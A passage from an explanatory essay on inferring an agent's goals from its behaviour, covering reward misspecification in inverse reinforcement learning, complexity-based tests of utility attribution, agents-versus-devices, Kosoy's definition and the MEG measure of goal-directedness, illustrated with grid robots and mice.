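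An observer can be wrong about how an agent chooses and still learn what it prefers. Suppose the observer assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, choosing noisily now but expecting to choose optimally later. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for agents that take each action at least some of the time, the inferred reward function is guaranteed to have the right optimal policies if and only if the agent takes the best actions most often. If a woman takes cake 60% of the time and salad the rest, the observer will infer that she prefers cake, whatever her reasons for taking salad. This is backwards if she prefers salad. To rank all policies correctly, rather than only find the best ones, the observer can be wrong only about the temperature, which sets how noisy the agent's choices are.

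To measure larger errors, Skalse and Abate first remove differences that don't affect how a reward function ranks policies, such as shaping and scale. The distance between two reward functions then ranges from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. By this measure, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to the largest possible error in the inferred reward. Suppose the woman chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1. If cake is worth 0.01 more to her than salad, she takes it 50.25% of the time. If it is worth 0.01 less, she takes it 49.75% of the time. An observer who misjudges the frequency by half a percentage point can therefore infer the opposite preference.

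The proof uses only reward functions close to zero, and Skalse and Abate accept that agents are unlikely to have such functions. If the agent takes cake 80% of the time, the same error raises the inferred difference only from 1.39 to 1.42.

A slightly wrong discount factor can mislead an observer even when the agent's preferences are strong. Take the cat that leaves room A 80% of the time and stays in room B 80% of the time, and suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 when it is really 0.9. The observer can still choose any values V for the rooms and find a reward function that fits:

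r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − 0.89V(s′)

= log π(a | s) + [V(s) − 0.9V(s′)] + 0.01V(s′).

The term in square brackets is harmless shaping under the true discount factor. The last term is a false reward for entering or staying in a room. If the observer has chosen 0 for V(A) and −1,000 for V(B), the cat seems to lose 10 at every step that ends in B. With the right discount factor, every reward function that fits makes moving permanently to B 13.86 better than never leaving A. The observer's reward function makes the move 86.14 worse, so a helper who used that function would shut the cat in A.

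Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor can cause an error of at least 0.5 on their scale, as long as the agent's actions can affect where it ends up. They prove the same for a mistake about how the environment responds to actions. Both results hold for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and softmax agents, but they concern the worst case among all reward functions. If the observer rightly assumes that the cat's reward depends only on the room, using 0.89 raises the inferred advantage of B only from 1.54 to 1.56.

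## When is a utility function a simpler account than the behaviour itself?

One proposal is that an observer should attribute a utility function to an agent only if the function and a fixed, competent planner together take less space to describe than the agent's policy. The planner is the same for every agent, so the observer can't adjust it to make a strange goal fit. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't help when the planner is unknown, but this proposal assumes that the observer knows it.

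### A robot on a grid

Suppose a robot moves on a ten-by-ten grid and can go up, down, left or right from each cell. Specifying one of four actions takes two bits, so a table of the whole policy, with one action for each of the 100 cells, takes 200 bits. Suppose the robot always takes a shortest route to cell 37, where its trip ends, and makes its up or down moves first. Specifying one of 100 cells takes about 7 bits. If a program that finds such routes takes 150 bits, the goal and the planner together take about 157, which is less than the table's 200, so the robot passes the test. Encoding the record function, which only restates the policy, still takes 200 bits because it includes all 100 actions.

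There are 2²⁰⁰ policies but fewer than 2¹⁵⁸ descriptions of 157 bits or less, so fewer than one policy in 4 trillion has a description that short. Describing the goal instead of listing the action for every cell saves more bits on larger grids. With 1,024 cells, the table of actions takes 2,048 bits and the goal only 10.

A robot can fail the test even when it is plainly heading for a goal. From 81 of the 100 cells, two moves both lie on a shortest route to cell 37. If the robot chooses between them irregularly, the observer needs 81 more bits to record its choices and two more for the action listed for cell 37. The account by goal and planner then takes 240 bits, which is longer than the table. On the larger grid, the same account would take 1,123 bits and the robot would pass easily.

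A more serious difficulty is that these lengths depend on the language. Suppose the language lets a utility function call the planner. The observer can then restate the policy as "1 for the action the planner would take if the goal were cell 37, and 0 for any other action". If the extra wording adds 10 bits, the function that restates the policy takes only 17 bits.

| Account of the robot | Utility function | Planner | Total |
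|---|---|---|---|
| Table of actions | – | – | 200 bits |
| Goal cell | 7 bits | 150 bits | 157 bits |
| Restating function, written out cell by cell | 200 bits | 150 bits | 350 bits |
| Restating function that calls the planner | 17 bits | 150 bits | 167 bits |

The 10 extra bits stay the same however complicated the goal is, so description length hardly distinguishes a robot whose goal is to be in cell 37 from one whose goal is to move as if it had that goal.

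The comparison with the policy has a similar problem. The goal and the planner together take 43 fewer bits to describe than the table of actions, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that they can't be much simpler than the shortest program for the policy.

### Restricting the language or charging for computation

The observer can restore the gap by restricting what a utility function may mention. If it may only assign values to cells, the restating function is ruled out. If it may also list actions but not call the planner, the restating function takes 200 bits again. The observer needs a reason for the restriction, and the robot's movements don't provide one. An engineer who knows that the robot's software compares locations does have a reason. Without such knowledge, the observer is deciding in advance which differences matter, as Lewis did with natural properties.

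The observer can instead add a penalty for the time the utility function takes to run. Checking whether the robot is in cell 37 takes one comparison. The short restating function has to run the planner, which may examine all 400 moves on the grid. If the penalty is one bit for each doubling of the running time, this adds about 9 bits, bringing the function's total to 26 bits instead of 17. The gap between the two functions is still small because routes on a grid are easy to find. In a puzzle where the planner has to search every sequence of 50 moves with four options each, the penalty would be 100 bits, even though a solution might still be easy to check.

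The penalty for running time has to apply to the utility function separately. If the observer penalises only the running time of the whole account, both accounts include the time spent planning, and they again differ by only a few bits. One justification for a separate penalty is that we usually call behaviour goal-directed when the goal is easy to recognise but hard to reach. Another is that observers have limited computing power. Neither reason determines how many bits to add per second of computing, so the observer has to choose.

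### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways to predict what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and how the system is built. One who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thought the intentional stance was justified when it is useful for prediction.

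In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this idea into a calculation, which they illustrate with some of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics is simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". For a network trained to play Go, a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. However, that goal doesn't give us the exact moves, because nobody can calculate perfect play.

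Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it optimises. Let M_d and M_g be the probabilities of the observed actions under each kind of description:

M_d = Σ w_d P(actions | device d), with the sum over all devices,

M_g = Σ w_u P(actions | agent with utility function u), with the sum over all utility functions.

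The weights can favour short descriptions, for example by giving a device described in ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g/(M_g + M_d).

In this model, an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise, and the calculation averages over possible values of ε. The observer therefore doesn't have to reproduce every move exactly, which helps with the robot that chooses irregularly between equally short routes.

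The method was tested on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. An agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal. A device's next move depended on its last move and what was in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower scores are better.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
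| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon is strong evidence of an agent, because a simple device would be unlikely to reach such an awkward place at all. In the fifth row, agents may occasionally change goals. If they were limited to one fixed goal, they would score 92.1 there and the triangle would look like a device. In the last row, the method gives a 92% probability to a device, but assigning each move a probability of one in four would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The method only compares the two descriptions with each other, so it can favour one even when both fit poorly.

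The problem of language returns when the devices include every possible program. One of these programs is an interpreter that can run any agent, so any agent can be described as a device by adding the interpreter's fixed length to the description. However long the observer watches, the odds in favour of an agent can't exceed a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest weights that also penalise slow devices. But their model doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest weighting a utility function of ℓ bits by 2^(−2ℓ). In the robot's case, the goal then counts as 14 bits and the written-out restating function as 400, which is twice as much as the table.

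### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, whose review of Shah's argument came up earlier, also proposed a definition that uses complexity. It begins with how hard it would be to do as well by luck. For a policy π and a utility function U,

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as π according to U).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10. Let K(U) be the length of the shortest program for U. The probability that the agent has the utility function U is then proportional to

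2^(g(π | U) − K(U)).

An agent probably has a given goal if the goal is simple and the agent is unusually good at achieving it. The largest value of g − K(U) over all utility functions U measures how agent-like the policy is, where g is how unusually well the policy does at maximising U and K(U) is the complexity of U.

The result depends on what "random policy" means. If every table of actions is equally likely, a policy reaches cell 37 as fast as the robot from every starting cell with probability 2⁻¹¹⁷. One action in four is right in the 18 other cells in cell 37's row and column, two in four are right in the remaining 81 cells, and any action will do in cell 37 itself. Only one table in 2²⁰⁰ satisfies the restating function. Here each utility function must include any planner it uses, so the restating function takes 167 bits, or 170 on the larger grid.

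| Grid and random policies | g − K for the goal cell | g − K for the restating function |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cells, all tables equally likely | 117 − 7 = 110 | 200 − 167 = 33 |
| 1,024 cells, all tables equally likely | 1,085 − 10 = 1,075 | 2,048 − 170 = 1,878 |
| 1,024 cells, short programs more likely | At most 160 − 10 = 150 | At most 160 − 170 = −10 |

On the larger grid, equal probabilities make the restating function the better explanation, because it gains two bits for each extra cell without getting longer. In the last row, each program that produces a policy has a weight of 2 to the minus its length. The goal and planner take 160 bits, so a random policy matches the robot's with a probability of at least about 2⁻¹⁶⁰, and g can't be much above 160 for any utility function. The restating function contains the same program, so it gains nothing.

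An earlier version of the definition also covers the agent's beliefs. Someone who never leaves home is behaving optimally if she believes that going out leads to disaster, so strange beliefs can rationalise any policy just as strange desires can. In this version, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some U and some beliefs, every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

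K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g.

D measures how far the beliefs are from a standard starting point that favours simple environments. A robot that always goes up has a very short policy, so it scores close to zero at best.

A commenter on Kosoy's overview of this research, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, objected that a very capable agent can score low too. A program that searches through every possible plan can be short even if it takes very long to run. Its policy is then only slightly more complex than its goal. Kosoy agreed that this was important and described the version that ignores computational resources as a toy model. A more realistic version would replace K with a measure that also counts the time and memory a program uses, so that a policy that takes enormous computation to produce counts as complex even if its code is short.

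In the same discussion, Kosoy withdrew a conjecture that sufficiently intelligent agents have an essentially unique utility function. A Go player's strategy needn't change if the utility of some weird position falls from −1 to −1.01. More generally, an observer can often set the utility to zero after an action the agent never takes. So the definition can favour a simple goal over the restating function without determining every utility value.

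### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict an agent if we assume that it has a particular goal. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function U, it uses the softmax policies described earlier, which are as random as possible for the utility they achieve. Let π_β be the softmax policy for U, where β is 1 divided by the temperature. For a Markov decision process,

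MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k))].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, k is the number of actions, and β may be negative or infinite. An observer who guesses at random scores log(1/k).

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the softmax policy that best predicts it does the same. The average log probability this policy gives the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always moves away from it, because β may be negative. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

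The researchers then computed MEG in a windy grid of 40 squares with a cliff along the top. They found an optimal policy for each of four goal regions and measured its MEG against both the true reward and the best utility function over squares that a neural network could find.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
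| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the region grows, more policies reach it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to get there. The score for the true reward mostly falls. The other score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. The function with the highest score is therefore not the one that produced the behaviour. In the first row, the search should have scored at least as high as the true reward, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best function.

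In another test, the agent took 10% or 50% of its actions at random. At 10%, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best function found. At 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The true reward probably scored low because of the cliff, since a softmax agent rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas these agents made them as often as minor ones.

MEG depends on what the utility function may refer to. The next table applies the formula to several mice.

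| What the mouse does | Utility depends on getting cheese | Utility depends on direction | Utility depends on direction and where the cheese is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes either way at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, every mouse that doesn't randomise gets the top score. The restating function can be used to prove this in general. As β grows, its softmax policy takes the rewarded action with a probability approaching 1. The logarithm of that probability approaches zero, so each decision contributes log k, the maximum. If the policy randomises, its logarithm again serves as a utility function that reproduces it exactly. When the utility function is this unrestricted, MEG measures only how far the policy is from random, and the 100-cell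 robot would score log 4 = 1.39 per move whatever its table contained.

MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. To avoid this, they leave the agent's actions out of the utility function, and they mention a penalty for complex functions as an alternative. Leaving out actions works only if the states don't record them.

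Even with suitable variables, MEG may not distinguish an agent's final goal from a means to it. If the mouse's movements affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues' theorem implies that the mouse's MEG score is at least as high for getting the cheese as for relieving hunger.

### Is goal-directedness relative to the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Two of their examples alter a scenario with a mouse and some cheese. In the first, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour. In the second, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants to reach the black hole from one that wanders at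 random.

MEG gives zero in both cases. If every policy yields the same utility, the only softmax policy is the random one, which predicts no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example, but say a score of zero doesn't show that there is no goal, since every possible behaviour would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues similarly treat a low score as a lack of evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do and then how fully it uses that ability, which could distinguish inability from indifference.

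If falling into the black hole from the left and falling in from the right count as different outcomes, a mouse that always goes left can score 0.69. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the result depends on the observer's ontology, meaning the kinds of things and events the model distinguishes. They raise the same difficulty for cheese, since the mouse might want this piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or keep it for later. They also point out that MEG models a single agent. When two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation can quickly become impractical.

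*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. It makes the broader argument that an observer can judge whether something has each of these properties only relative to earlier choices, which together form a reference frame. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can count as having the goal of setting it to 20°. A rock can count as wanting to roll downhill, or to convince everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a further principle to rule out such goals as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary.

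The boundary between agent and environment also affects the measures above. If researchers count a program's random number generator as part of the environment, a randomised policy may become deterministic, as it did for the player who rolled a die. If it does, it gets the top MEG score when utility is unrestricted. Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

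A score that depends on a frame can still make testable predictions. Suppose the observer states in advance that the robot takes a shortest route to some single cell, then watches its actions in 30 of the 100 cells. If the robot chose each action at random, the chance that any of the 100 possible goals would fit all 30 actions would be less than one in 5 million. A goal that fits predicts that the robot will move closer to it from each of the remaining cells. The restating function would have fitted any 30 actions and would predict nothing about the other 70. Another observer may choose a different class of goals, and the two can compare their predictions. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could serve as a principle for choosing frames.

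The stated class can still leave out the goal that matters. Suppose the robot's charger has always stood in cell 37. An observer who considers only fixed cells as goals will predict every trip correctly until someone moves the charger. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the observed conditions, and that the same goal may predict poorly in others. An observer who also considers "go to the charger" has a reason to move the charger and watch where the robot goes.
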